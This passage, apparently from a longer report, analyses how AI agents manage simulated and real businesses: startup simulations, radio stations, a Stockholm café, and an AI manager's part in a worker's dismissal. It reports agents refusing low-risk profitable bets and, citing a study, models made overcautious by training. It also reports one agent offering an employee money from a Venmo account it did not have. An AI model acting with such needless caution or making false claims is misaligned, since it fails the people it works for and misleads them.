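In its account of the June results, The Decoder already described Opus 4.7 as responding to setbacks mainly by cutting costs and preserving cash, and the revision didn't change that description. It did change the description of Opus 4.8, which in June was said, like GPT-5.5, to keep trying new strategies as conditions changed. The case for calling Opus 4.7 passive in this simulation is therefore reasonably good, and stronger than the case for Opus 4.8.

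### What an idle company would have kept

$70,620 is a surprisingly low result for an agent that started with $1 million and guarded its cash, so caution may not explain the low scores. We can check whether inactivity could account for the loss by estimating what an almost idle agent would have had left.

In the simulation, new customers come only from advertising and referrals by existing customers. A company that has no customers and buys no advertising therefore never gets a customer. It has no usage to pay for, and it can set its spending on development, research and support to zero. Its only remaining cost is the computing capacity it rents.

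The published description doesn't give the price of the cheapest capacity. Fable 5's own code supplies an upper limit. On day 469 it budgeted $9,310 a week for capacity, or $1,330 a day, while serving about 7,000 subscribers. (Working through the code with that figure reproduces its forecast of an $8,500 profit for the week, so the amount is indeed weekly.) An idle company would need no more capacity than this, and the cheapest option can't cost more than the one Fable 5 was using. If the price stays the same throughout, the idle company spends at most

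500 × $1,330 = $665,000

and finishes with at least $335,000. It would probably keep a good deal more, because a company with no subscribers could rent the smallest option available. Even if it had to spend another $100 a day on operations, it would finish with $285,000, about four times as much as Opus 4.7.

Twelve of the 16 models finished with less than $335,000 in their best run, including the four that went bankrupt every time. They can't have lost that much through inactivity alone, so they must have spent money that they never earned back. Qwen 3.7 Max finished slightly above $335,000, so it could have done better or worse than an idle company.

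Grok 4.20 was among the fastest to fail, going bankrupt after 36 days on average, so it was losing almost $28,000 a day. Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro went bankrupt every time. All three put less than 20 percent of their advertising money into the best channel for each customer group, which is worse than choosing channels at random. When the researchers asked them to forecast their cash four weeks ahead, they also made much larger errors than Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

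GPT-5.5 would have done far better if it had been more passive. It had $6.58 million at one point, but its best completed run ended with $33,260. An agent with $6.58 million could have dismissed its customers, spent another 500 days renting capacity it didn't need and still finished with more than $5.9 million.

Both spending and inaction may explain Opus 4.7's result. Suppose an agent invests as heavily as Fable 5 did and has $626,000 left on day 30. If it then becomes too cautious, lets its customers leave and keeps paying $1,330 a day for capacity, it will have spent almost everything by day 500. Its early spending may have been sensible, but the money was wasted because the agent stopped before the investment could pay off. The final balance alone doesn't show whether this happened or the agent spent badly and then sensibly cut back. As *AutoVend* points out, final outcomes reveal little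 about why agents succeed or fail, and some newer evaluations attribute gains and losses to individual actions. Weekly records of Opus 4.7's cash and spending would help show which happened in its case.

The researchers also tried a 50-day version, in which they told the agents to maximise their cash over that period. None of the models tested finished above its starting balance of $1 million. The researchers take this as evidence that most models are weak even at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. A profit may have been possible, since The Decoder reported in June that GPT-5.5 had made one in an earlier version of the test. But we can't tell whether the agents did too much or too little unless we know how far below $1 million they finished. An idle company would lose at most $66,500 in 50 days, while an agent that invests for growth may not have time to recover its costs.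 Fable 5 was still down by more than a third on day 30 of its best long run.

### A program that never changes its mind

The fixed-rule program makes few decisions but keeps spending money. It charges fixed prices and concentrates on one customer group throughout. Every day it spends $6,000 on improving the product for that group and $200 on general development, and from day 20 it adds $750 of advertising. It pays for support in proportion to its subscriber count and adjusts its capacity once a week. It doesn't read customers' complaints, research the market or negotiate.

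This program would look more passive than Opus 4.7 if judged only by how many different actions it took. Its success suggests that an agent can make money without constantly inventing strategies, but that it must keep paying for what attracts and retains customers, even in weeks when its balance is falling.

The program had a safety rule that stopped its optional spending if cash fell to a set floor. Floors of $100,000 and $300,000 gave identical results, which implies that its cash never fell to $300,000 and that it could afford the steady investment without coming close to bankruptcy.

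The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents. The researchers tested 24 versions of the program on the same seed and reported the best one. The program also chose its advertising channel from the simulation's own table of how well each channel works, while the agents had to work this out from their sales records. The result is good evidence that a steady strategy could make $15.76 million in this market, but not that a cautious manager without inside knowledge would have found it.

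### When withdrawing pays

A business that stops spending on advertising and development can keep more of what its existing customers pay, and they will go on paying for a while. This strategy, called harvesting, gives up future customers for cash now. It makes more sense as the end of the simulation approaches, because a customer who joins on day 450 has only a month or two of bills left to pay.

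GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers faster than any other leading model, then gradually let their number fall to zero by day 420. It finished with $11.3 million. The last 80 days without customers cost it little compared with what it had already made, although its activity in that period alone could look like severe passivity. At $1,330 a day, renting capacity would have cost $106,400, less than 1 percent of its final balance. It may also have given up some subscription income, but how much depends on what keeping those customers would have cost.

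Fable 5 kept serving customers into the final week but gained little from it. Its code records a balance of $12,587,222 on day 469, and it ended about $43,000 higher. Staying active helped, since an idle company would have lost money over the same month, but the difference was trivial compared with the $12.6 million it already had. An assessor would learn very little about which agent managed the company better by counting actions in the closing weeks.

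Opus 4.8 is harder to judge. It built a larger customer base than Fable 5 early in the run, then dropped to zero customers around the middle, with hundreds of days left. It made $2.4 million, less than a quarter of what GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 made in the same simulated market, so more profitable strategies existed. Its memos show that it turned to harvesting after the early growth.

But it isn't clear how much Opus 4.8 could have saved by then. Its code from day 231 records that about 16,000 subscriptions came due for renewal in one week and some 13,700 of them ended. In one category of customer, all 10,613 cancelled. An agent that sees most of its customers leaving may be right to collect what it can, even if its own earlier neglect drove them away. To call the withdrawal passive, we would need to know whether spending on quality or cutting prices at that point could have kept enough customers.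 Someone could test this by restarting the simulation from a saved copy of day 231 and trying those alternatives.

The June results make harvesting look even better. The Decoder says that Opus 4.8 fell to zero customers halfway through that version too, while GPT-5.5 kept its customers. Opus 4.8 still finished $6.5 million ahead of GPT-5.5. The agent's mistake in the later run may have been to start harvesting before the company was big enough, or to lose customers it had meant to keep.

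### Passive in one test, first in another

Opus 4.7 finished behind Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in the startup simulation, but it led the mid-2026 standings for Vending-Bench 2, well ahead of both. An agent can't lead that test by closing its business and saving its cash, so Opus 4.7 doesn't always stop acting when it runs a business.

The vending and software simulations reward different habits, and *CEO-Bench* compares Fable 5's results in both. In Vending-Bench 2, its average balance grew fairly steadily from $500 to about $5,700 once it had found workable suppliers and products. A vending agent can buy a small batch of stock, sell it within days and use the proceeds to buy a little more, so its balance rarely has to fall for weeks before a purchase brings a return. An agent that avoids letting its cash fall could therefore do well in the vending business but badly in the software business.

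Opus 4.7 might therefore have a stable tendency to protect cash that helps it in one setting and hurts it in the other. It may have been too cautious even in Vending-Bench 2, where it leads, since the top models still fall far short of the estimate for good human play that Epoch AI cites. We can't tell from the scores alone whether it has this tendency, so we would need to compare how much of its available cash it invested in each simulation and how it reacted to losses.

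The harness also affects how often agents act. The researchers had Fable 5 run the same company through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had GPT-5.6 Sol run it through Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Both agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and finished with less money than they did with the researchers' own harness. The Decoder reported the same result for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in June. The researchers suspect the assistants' instructions, which are written for software engineering, but they haven't isolated the cause.

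Fable 5 was much less active in Claude Code than with a different harness, where it was the model that kept revising its plans almost to the end. A developer who saw only the Claude Code run could easily have concluded that Fable 5 was passive. For the same reason, the evidence on Opus 4.7 shows only that it settled early into saving money and waiting in its best run of this simulation, with this harness.

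## Bets not taken: investing and trying something new

An agent that guards its cash avoids bad bets as well as good ones, so its caution is a mistake only if some of the bets it refused were worth taking. A calculated bet has a positive expected return and risks no more than the business can afford to lose. Reports from the real businesses usually describe what an agent turned down but seldom give the odds, and without an estimate of the odds, nobody can call the refusal a mistake.

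### How large a bet should be

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how to size a favourable bet that a gambler can make again and again. Suppose the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of the bank each time. A win multiplies the bank by 1 + *bf*, where *b* is the profit on each dollar staked, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. If the chance of winning is *p*, the bank grows fastest in the long run when *f* maximises

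*p* log(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

and the maximum is at

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*

With a 60 percent chance of winning at even odds (*b* = 1), the gambler should stake 20 percent of the bank, which grows by about 2 percent per bet. At a stake of 40 percent, the bank slowly shrinks, even though each bet still has a positive expected return.

Take again the second vending machine, which costs $1,000, can't be resold and has a 60 percent chance of earning $4,000. A good site brings a profit of $3,000 on the $1,000, so *b* is 3 and the rule gives 0.6 − 0.4/3, or about 47 percent of the bank. The machine is therefore the ideal size of bet for a business with about $2,140. An agent can't buy half a machine, but by the same logarithmic measure, buying it still beats doing nothing for any business with more than about $1,200. A business with exactly $1,000 should refuse, because it would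 have a 40 percent chance of losing everything. (All this leaves aside the value of waiting for a test of the site.)

Kelly's rule assumes that the gambler knows the chance of winning. If the true chance is 55 percent at even odds, a gambler who believes it is 60 percent and stakes a fifth of the bank will see no long-run growth. For this reason, many investors stake half the Kelly amount. When the true chance is 60 percent, half the stake still gives three quarters of the growth, so an agent that bets less than the full Kelly amount isn't necessarily timid.

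An agent scored only on its expected final balance should ignore the Kelly criterion and stake everything on every bet, since each dollar staked at those odds returns $1.20 on average. After ten such bets, its expected balance is 6.2 times its starting balance, but the chance that it has any money left is only 0.6 percent. An agent that follows Kelly has an expected balance of 1.48 times the start. It finishes 22 percent up if it wins six bets and loses four, and its balance never reaches zero.

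The five-run average in Vending-Bench 2 rewards reckless agents in theory, but an agent that makes ten all-or-nothing bets in each run has a 97 percent chance of ending all five runs at zero. Ranking models by their best run, as the main *CEO-Bench* comparison does, favours boldness more reliably because failed runs don't count.

The real agents have had other goals. Anthropic's *Project Vend* prints part of the instructions for Claudius, which was told to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius therefore had a reason to keep a reserve. Mona's instructions at the Stockholm café, as described in AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), don't indicate how much risk its owners would accept. Anyone who calls either agent too cautious has to assume how much risk its owners wanted it to take.

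### A six-pack for $100 and a free coffee

Some of the bets were so small that the owners' taste for risk hardly matters. In Claudius's first month, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the US for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions.

The sale would have earned $85 over cost, less delivery and whatever Andon Labs charged for handling. If the customer had backed out and nobody else had wanted the cans, Claudius would have lost about $15. Before those extra charges, buying the drink was worthwhile if the customer was more than 15 percent likely to pay. Claudius could also have asked for the money first, which would have removed nearly all the risk.

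Anthropic's staff enjoyed testing Claudius, and the customer may not have meant the offer seriously. Asking for payment in advance would have settled that too. Claudius had the necessary skill, since it quickly found two suppliers when somebody asked for a Dutch chocolate milk. It also announced a pre-order service for special items after an employee suggested it. The decision was a poor one, though the model that made it is now long out of date. Because taking the offer involved very little risk, the case is better evidence of how well the agent spotted opportunities than of its willingness to take them.

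Claudius also rarely experimented with prices, even though trying a new one costs almost nothing. Anthropic reports that Claudius raised a price in response to strong demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a Sumo Citrus. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that offered the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out.

More recently, after GPT-5.5 took over running the café, an influencer who claimed to have 17,000 followers offered to advertise it in return for something free. The agent refused. Petersson, who told the story in his conference talk, thought the exchange looked like a worthwhile investment.

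He is probably right, although nobody tested it. The voucher deal in the café's first weeks priced a coffee at about $3.17, so if the influencer wanted a coffee or two, a handful of extra customers from the 17,000 followers would have covered the cost. But the followers may not live anywhere near Stockholm, the follower count may be false, and rewarding anyone who claims an audience will soon attract more such requests. The agent could have limited most of these risks by handing over the coffee after the post appeared and giving followers a code to mention at the counter. It could then have used the number of customers who mentioned the code to decide whether to accept the next such offer. By refusing outright, it saved a few dollars but gave up that information.

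### Radio stations that spent every dollar on songs

The four radio agents showed little caution with money. Each started with $20, which was enough for only a few songs, according to Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026). O'Brien (2026) reported for The Verge that their instructions were to develop a radio personality and turn a profit, and included the line "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever."

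A business with no end date ought to favour investment, since a $5 song that brings in an extra ten cents a day pays for itself in 50 days and earns money from then on. According to Watson's *«Unerträglich»*, a Swiss report, the AI-run radio stations started in December 2025, took in a few hundred dollars between them and spent all of it on more music licences. Antena 3's *Patru modele AI și-au făcut propriile posturi de radio* reports that the Gemini station thanked a listener for a $3 donation and promised to spend it on the music library.

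Petersson thinks this is poor business. He showed a chart of daily income and spending in which money went out almost as soon as it came in, and said the agents never did any clever long-term thinking. But the chart shows only when the agents spent the money. A music library lasts, and cash in a radio station's account earns nothing, so buying songs right away could be the best use of the money.

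Whether it was depends on how much the songs earned. By the totals Shimabukuro gave in August, the Claude station took in about 24 cents per hour of listening. At that average rate, a $5 song would need to attract 21 extra hours to cover its price, a small fraction of the station's 11,200 listening hours. But the hundredth song probably attracts fewer listeners than the tenth, and donations and sponsorships don't rise in proportion to listening. An agent could have compared listening in weeks with and without new music, but there is no report that any did.

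The Claude station's purchases are the hardest to justify. The Decoder reports that the station spent the rest of its budget on protest songs during a spell of political activism. The Decoder identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, but Andon Labs' post lists Claude Opus 4.7, so the model may have changed during the experiment.

Not every station always emptied its account. Bug's Croatian article *Može li umjetna inteligencija samostalno voditi radio stanicu?* repeats the claim that the stations spent their income immediately, but it also gives balances from one Saturday afternoon. Claude's station had $1.80 and GPT's had $53, more than twice its starting money. Two balances from one day can't establish a habit, but GPT's, at least, doesn't fit the claim.

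Advertising is a better candidate for the missed bet. O'Brien reports that by May only Gemini had found a sponsor, for $45. Petersson later described a company that emailed a station and offered about $250 for an advertising slot, which the station accepted. That deal paid more than twelve times a station's starting capital, and writing to local businesses costs only the tokens. The agents may have tried to find sponsors and failed, since small advertisers have little reason to sponsor a station with few listeners. If they didn't try, they passed up a bet they could have made with an empty bank account.

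### Why the café stopped selling food

The Stockholm café once offered a fuller menu. AFP's *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* mentions avocado toast, and The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* lists cinnamon and cardamom buns. By November, the display case was empty, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account that seems to draw on Tuutti's article.

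Rubel Ali, one of the café's two baristas, said that Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer. It did this to stop the café throwing away unsold pastries. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps for a long time at room temperature. Ali said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and walked out, some saying they wouldn't return.

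Throwing away some food is normal for a café. Suppose a pastry costs $1.50 and sells for $4, so the café gains $2.50 if it sells and loses $1.50 if it doesn't. The agent should order another pastry whenever its chance of selling is above 1.50/4.00, or 37.5 percent. A café that follows this rule will often have leftovers at closing time, and one that never has any is ordering too little. The threshold is lower still if people who come in for a pastry also buy a coffee. The same reasoning holds for any food that sells for well above its cost.

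Tuutti found so few daily purchases that a full display case would have been wasteful, but the agent had options between a full case and an empty one. It could have ordered four buns a day for two weeks (ten working days), which would have cost $60 at the prices above, and recorded how many sold and when. Or it could have tried sandwiches that keep overnight. The purchase count doesn't justify the decision either, because it leaves out everyone who came for lunch and found none.

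It isn't clear how much Mona knew about those people. Customers complained to the barista, and they can also talk to the agent on the café's telephone, but Kenh14 says that in November the telephone only gave an automatic answer about opening hours. If nobody passed the complaints on, the agent failed to look for demand rather than ignoring demand it knew about. A sensible manager who removed all the fresh food would at least ask the staff what customers had said.

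### How the café justified its opening hours

The same kind of gap in the records led Mona to an odd conclusion about the café's opening hours, which The Northern Voices listed as 11:00 to 17:00 every day. Petersson points out that the café had never been open at any other time. While GPT-5.5 was in charge, Andon Labs asked the agent to justify the hours. It checked when past customers had bought most, found no sales outside the opening hours, and concluded that the current hours were the best ones.

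The café's sales in any hour depend on how many people want coffee and whether the door is open. When the door is locked, sales are zero whether nobody is outside or forty people are. The agent took the lack of sales at nine o'clock as evidence that nobody wanted coffee then, but the café had no sales because the agent kept it closed until 11:00. More sales records can't correct this mistake, because even ten years of them would show zero sales at nine if the café always opened at 11:00.

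Statisticians call the general problem off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one policy would do from records made under another. A common method weights each recorded result by how often the new policy would make that choice, divided by how often the old one did. If the café had opened at 9:00 on a random one day in ten, each of those days would count ten times in a rough estimate of what opening at 9:00 every day would bring. If the café never opened at 9:00, the method would require dividing by zero, so the agent would have to use other information, such as a neighbouring café's trade, or run a trial.

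Simply opening two hours earlier might be a bad trial. If a barista costs $25 an hour and each purchase leaves $3 after ingredients, the café would need about 17 extra purchases a day to cover the additional $50 in wages, and it usually has fewer than ten in total. So the agent's conclusion could be right even though its argument didn't support it.

Moving the hours is much cheaper than adding to them. The café could open from 9:00 to 15:00 on Tuesdays and Thursdays for three weeks, keeping its normal hours on Mondays and Wednesdays, then swap the two pairs of days for another three weeks. It would put the times on the door and its website. The six weeks would give twelve early days and twelve normal ones, with each of the four weekdays appearing equally often in both groups. The agent should compare takings for the whole day, because some people who come at nine would otherwise have come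 at noon.

Closing at 15:00 on twelve days would put about 32 purchases at risk, or roughly $100 of sales, assuming eight purchases spread evenly through each day. The wage bill would stay the same. AFP describes the area as residential, so people on their way to work might well want coffee before eleven.

The café has so little trade that the trial would detect only a large effect. Each group of twelve days would have about 96 purchases, and chance alone could easily make the two totals differ by 14. A gain of fewer than about 28 purchases, or 30 percent, would be hard to tell from luck. This limit is acceptable because a café in this position needs a large improvement. Regular customers take time to learn new hours, so the agent should give more weight to the last week of each period.

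Andon Labs' wording may have encouraged the mistake, because asking an agent to justify its hours invites it to defend them. A person asked the same question might also cite whatever figures were available. A fairer test of whether the agent can explore would be to ask how it would find the best opening hours, or to give it no prompt and see whether it ever tries different ones.

### What experiments on exploration have found

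Researchers study this behaviour in a much simpler setting, a game called a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses among several buttons, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. Pressing the button that has paid best so far is called exploiting, and pressing another to learn what it pays is called exploring.

A player who only exploits can get stuck very early. Suppose one button pays 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. A greedy player presses each once, then always chooses the one with the higher average. There is a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the better button fails on its one press while the worse button pays. The better button's average is then zero while the other's always stays above zero, so the player never presses the better button again. Mona's decision on pastries has the same structure,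 because a few bad weeks in the summer ended the purchases that could have shown whether things had improved.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) had models choose among five buttons over 100 rounds. In the harder version, the best button gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. Only one arrangement produced satisfactory exploration, in which GPT-4 was told to reason step by step and outside software summarised the results so far. In most other cases, models often settled on a button early and never returned to the best one.

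In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons by testing three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, in games of 50 rounds. The larger models tried about 65 percent of the buttons when a game had ten, but only about 45 percent when it had twenty, although they had enough rounds to press every button twice.

The models often worked out which button they should press and then pressed a different one. The researchers asked them to use a standard method that adds a bonus to the score of any button the player has seldom pressed. About 87 percent of the written calculations were correct. But even after a correct calculation, the models pressed the recommended button only 21 percent of the time and the button with the best record so far 58 percent of the time. The café agent might likewise explain market research well and still never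 try opening at nine.

Training the Gemma models with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for good results, led them to explore more. Making the model try every button once at the start was a cruder remedy but helped even more. With it, the largest model performed almost as well as the standard method. This suggests that its main weakness was failing to collect information, since it could use what it had fairly well.

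*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), by Keegan Harris and Aleksandrs Slivkins, reports mixed results. In its tasks, models were often poor at choosing the best option from past results, and even with help they did worse than a simple linear regression. But they were useful for suggesting promising candidates when there were a huge number of possible options and the options had meanings, as products and advertisements do.

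Models that reason at length before answering seem to explore better. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most of the models did worse than people, but o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did better. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. Reasoning models did about as well as people on a simple task with fixed payouts, but adapted less well when the payouts kept changing. That weakness is the more worrying result for a business like a café, whose trade changes with the seasons.

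An agent can explore too little without being averse to risk. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave four models $100 each and a slot machine that won 30 percent of the time and paid three times the stake. A win earns a net two times the stake, so Kelly's rule gives 0.3 − 0.7/2, or minus 5 percent, which means the right choice is not to bet. The models could stop at any time. Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt in about 48 percent of its games when the models could choose the size of their bets, but bankruptcies were rare when the size was fixed.

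In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained a model further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, and it became less willing to put money into risky investments. With too much of this training, its investment advice became severely overcautious. A model's willingness to take risks therefore depends on its training as well as on the task, so "risk-averse" is unlikely to describe its behavior in every business.

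These experiments tested models that are one or more generations old, so their percentages don't apply to GPT-5.5 or its successors. The tasks are also far easier than running a shop in some ways, because the experimenter lists every option, the result arrives at once, and a bad choice uses up one round. A café agent has to think of opening at nine before it can try it, then wait weeks for a noisy result while it pays wages.

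Longer tasks could make exploration look better or worse. An agent with email and a search tool can learn from suppliers and competitors without risking anything, which the player of a bandit game can't do. But it can also spend its time on routine work that looks useful and stop trying new things without noticing. Strong models from the same developer can also differ a lot over long periods, as Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 did in *CEO-Bench*.

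Bandit results are most relevant to business decisions that resemble the game, with a few known options that the agent can try cheaply and repeatedly, such as prices, opening hours or a small daily order of buns. For these, the harness could make the agent try each reasonable option before it settles on one, a remedy that worked for Gemma. The results are less relevant to leasing a shop or choosing which business to run, because the agent may get only one attempt and can't learn the odds through repetition.

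## Hard choices postponed or passed to someone else

A dismissal, unlike a change in opening hours, is hard to undo, and much of the harm from a mistake falls on the worker. Human managers often put dismissals off for these reasons. At Andon Market, the AI manager Luna let one worker's lateness continue until Andon Labs' staff raised it.

### The dismissal at Andon Market

Andon Labs announced on 14 August 2026 that Luna had fired an employee, and TIME reported it the same day in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). The company knew of no earlier case of an AI boss firing a human. Employers had already used algorithms to dismiss people, as Nasha Niva's *AI Network First Self-Fires a Person* points out, so the new element was a language model acting as the worker's manager. The dismissal probably came before the announcement, since LobsterBlog's *The Leniency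 Was the Leash* (2026) places it in July. Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, according to the company's announcement, which NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces.

TechFeed reports that Luna had written an employee handbook six days before the hire. Its attendance policy allowed a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and reduced hours or dismissal for further lateness after a warning. Luna then lost track of the handbook.

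The worker went on to arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts and opened the shop 68 minutes late one Sunday when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. The worker also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes Luna's reply to a message that the worker would arrive at 10:45. Luna wrote that this was no problem because the shop was always quiet between ten and eleven. The worker clocked in at 11:08.

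The worker must have met the conditions for a written warning early on. They were late for 17 of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. All 17 fell within the shop's first four months, so at least three must have come within 30 days. But the policy counted only unexcused lateness, and Luna excused the worker each time. On a generous reading, the rule would therefore never have applied to anyone Luna kept excusing.

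Andon Labs' staff eventually stepped in, and Luna's recommendation changed with what they told it:

| What staff told Luna | What Luna recommended |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the lateness | No action |
| Search your memory for the handbook | A documented verbal warning and a coaching conversation |
| Formal conversations with the worker have already taken place | Dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative |

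Staff reviewed the last recommendation and carried out the dismissal. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised dismissing the person in a conversation, so a human had to do it.

In a message quoted by Mint, Luna first recommended a "documented verbal warning" and noted that no earlier formal step was on file. Several accounts describe this recommendation as a formal warning, but it was milder than the written warning that Luna's own policy provided for, even though Luna had already found the policy.

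### How far the humans steered the outcome

Both of Luna's recommendations broadly fit its handbook. When there was no warning on file, the next step was to issue one. Once staff said that formal conversations had taken place, including a written warning according to TechFeed, the policy allowed dismissal. Luna may have changed its recommendation because of this information rather than because of pressure.

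Staff also put some pressure on Luna by asking it to consider whether the worker was really the right fit. According to Nasha Niva, Petersson admitted to TIME that the question was leading and made the expected answer clear. Luna had already offered, when it proposed the verbal warning, to go further if staff saw a reason that it was "underweighting".

The reports disagree about the order of events. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) places the question about fit straight after the memory search. If that order is right, Luna had already received this hint when it proposed only a warning, and the news of earlier warnings probably changed its recommendation. Nasha Niva places the question after the first recommendation, together with that news, in which case their effects can't be separated.

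It is also unclear who had warned the worker. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. This conflicts with Luna's message that no formal step was on file, and with Andon Labs' finding that its AI managers never issued a warning for lateness. Perhaps Andon Labs' staff had spoken to the worker. If so, they were already doing part of Luna's job before they prompted Luna to do it.

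Andon Labs later replayed the scenario three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a further test, the much older GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20 percent of runs. The company concluded that most models would have done what Luna did, and that more capable models chose dismissal more consistently.

Since one current model declined to recommend dismissal in all three runs, the scenario probably didn't dictate the answer. But three runs are very few. A model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one in four chance of giving the same answer in all three. The replays also can't show what Luna would have done if the staff hadn't intervened. Andon Labs could measure how much the leading question influences the models by asking it about a worker who was late only twice and counting how many recommend an unjustified dismissal.

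The announcement that an AI boss had fired someone therefore overstates Luna's role. Andon Labs dismissed the worker on Luna's recommendation, after its staff had started the review, supplied a fact that was decisive under the policy and hinted at the answer. Luna wrote the case, drawing on the whole record and citing the worker's lateness, misuse of the card, ignored instructions and unreliability. It also preferred dismissal to the milder alternative it had set out.

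### Four months of saying yes

The late worker's case was part of a pattern. Andon Labs also published a four-month record of how Luna and Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, managed their staff. The agents approved all 26 requests for time off. Seven of these came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed, according to LobsterBlog. The agents also excused 27 late arrivals without giving a warning.

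The approval rate alone doesn't show that the agents managed badly. Some of the short-notice requests may have been for illness, and a good manager might also approve the other 19. The seven closures are harder to defend unless the agents first looked for cover, as Luna did when it found a gap in the rota just after the opening. The 27 late arrivals may come from very few people. If the dismissed worker's 17 are among them, that person accounts for nearly two thirds.

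The agents were also generous with money, paying above the market rate and raising their offers when workers asked. One offered to send an employee money from a personal Venmo account, which it didn't have. When an employee wanted to work every day in May to save for a car, Luna agreed, although California's labour law restricts such schedules and may require extra pay. Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one."

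Andon Labs tested models on cases where the interests of staff and business conflicted. GLM-5.2 sided with the employee 63 percent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 percent of the time. These figures don't show which model would be the better manager, because a good manager would side with the employee in some of these cases and with the business in others.

An employee who stayed at Andon Market told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, working under "a damn near non-entity". He had found the dismissed colleague unreliable and worried more about the shop's failure to make money. Leniency towards one worker can be unfair to the others, who have to cover that worker's absences and depend on the business surviving.

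According to Nasha Niva, TIME's article attributed part of the fall in the shop's bank balance to lenient management. That part is probably small, because the balance fell by about $38,800 in five months and rent alone for that period comes to $37,500.

### Forgetting, leniency, care or procrastination

Andon Labs' explanation is that the handbook disappeared from Luna's memory. This explains why Luna gave no written warning, because an agent can't apply a rule it no longer has. It explains less well why Luna never recorded the eleven late arrivals, since Luna didn't need the handbook to record them.

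The July incident, in which Luna told an employee "no stress, get here safe" and the employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, also suggests that forgetting isn't the whole explanation. News Anyway places this after the dismissal, so Luna had recently recovered its handbook and seen what unchecked lateness could lead to. But by then Luna was running on a different model, Claude Fable 5, and the handbook may have dropped out of its context again.

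Leniency fits more of the evidence. The agent didn't need to remember earlier events to see that approving each request for leave would close the shop. The same tendency appeared in two cities and with models from several developers. Leniency also explains why Luna's first proposal was milder than its own policy.

Luna was sometimes strict. When the worker wrote during a solo shift that they were heading out, Luna replied, "STOP, please do not leave", and told them to turn around if they had already gone. A camera then showed the shop empty with its door open. The harm was immediate and visible, which may be why Luna reacted so differently. But Luna also wrote in its incident report that the separation was "already greenlit", so it knew the worker's employment was ending when it replied. We can't tell whether it would have been as firm with an employee in good standing.

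Most of the late arrivals cost the shop little individually. If the shop had earned the $500 a day it needed to break even, spread over eight hours, an hour's closure would have cost about $63, and less in the quiet hour between ten and eleven. Luna's reply about the quiet hour was therefore a sensible answer to that one message. But Luna made the mistake of treating every late arrival as a separate event, so it never considered what to do about the worker.

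Luna may instead have been taking reasonable care over someone's job. Thirteen days after the opening, it wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that it could technically fire employees but wouldn't do so lightly, and would work with them first if their performance became an issue. Its preference for a warning before dismissal is consistent with that promise.

But concern for the worker's job was a reason to give a warning early. A warning would have taken almost no effort. The worker would have learned that the job was at risk while there was still time to keep it, and Luna would have learned whether the lateness would stop. An employer who says "no problem" 17 times and then dismisses someone has treated them worse than one who objected the third time. Reasonable concern can explain why Luna didn't recommend dismissal at first, but not why it did nothing for so long.

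Whether Luna procrastinated depends on whether we mean the decision to dismiss the worker or the decision to warn them. Waiting a few weeks to dismiss the worker could have been worthwhile if Luna had given a warning and was watching for improvement, but it learned nothing by delaying the warning itself. By the ninth shift, Luna had good reason to warn the worker, and no available account suggests that it lacked the authority. However, there is no evidence that it was considering whether to do so. The published messages contain no plan to address the lateness later, and Luna made a recommendation once staff raised the matter. The six recorded late arrivals are the best evidence of procrastination, since they show that Luna knew about part of the pattern. The case would be much stronger if its log showed that it reread those six entries together and still did nothing.

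Based on the published evidence, leniency best explains the missing warnings, and losing the handbook made the leniency worse by removing the rule that might have limited it.

### What Luna had to ask permission for

Luna may also have held back because it needed approval for some decisions. If so, some of what looks like avoidance at Andon Market came from the set-up.

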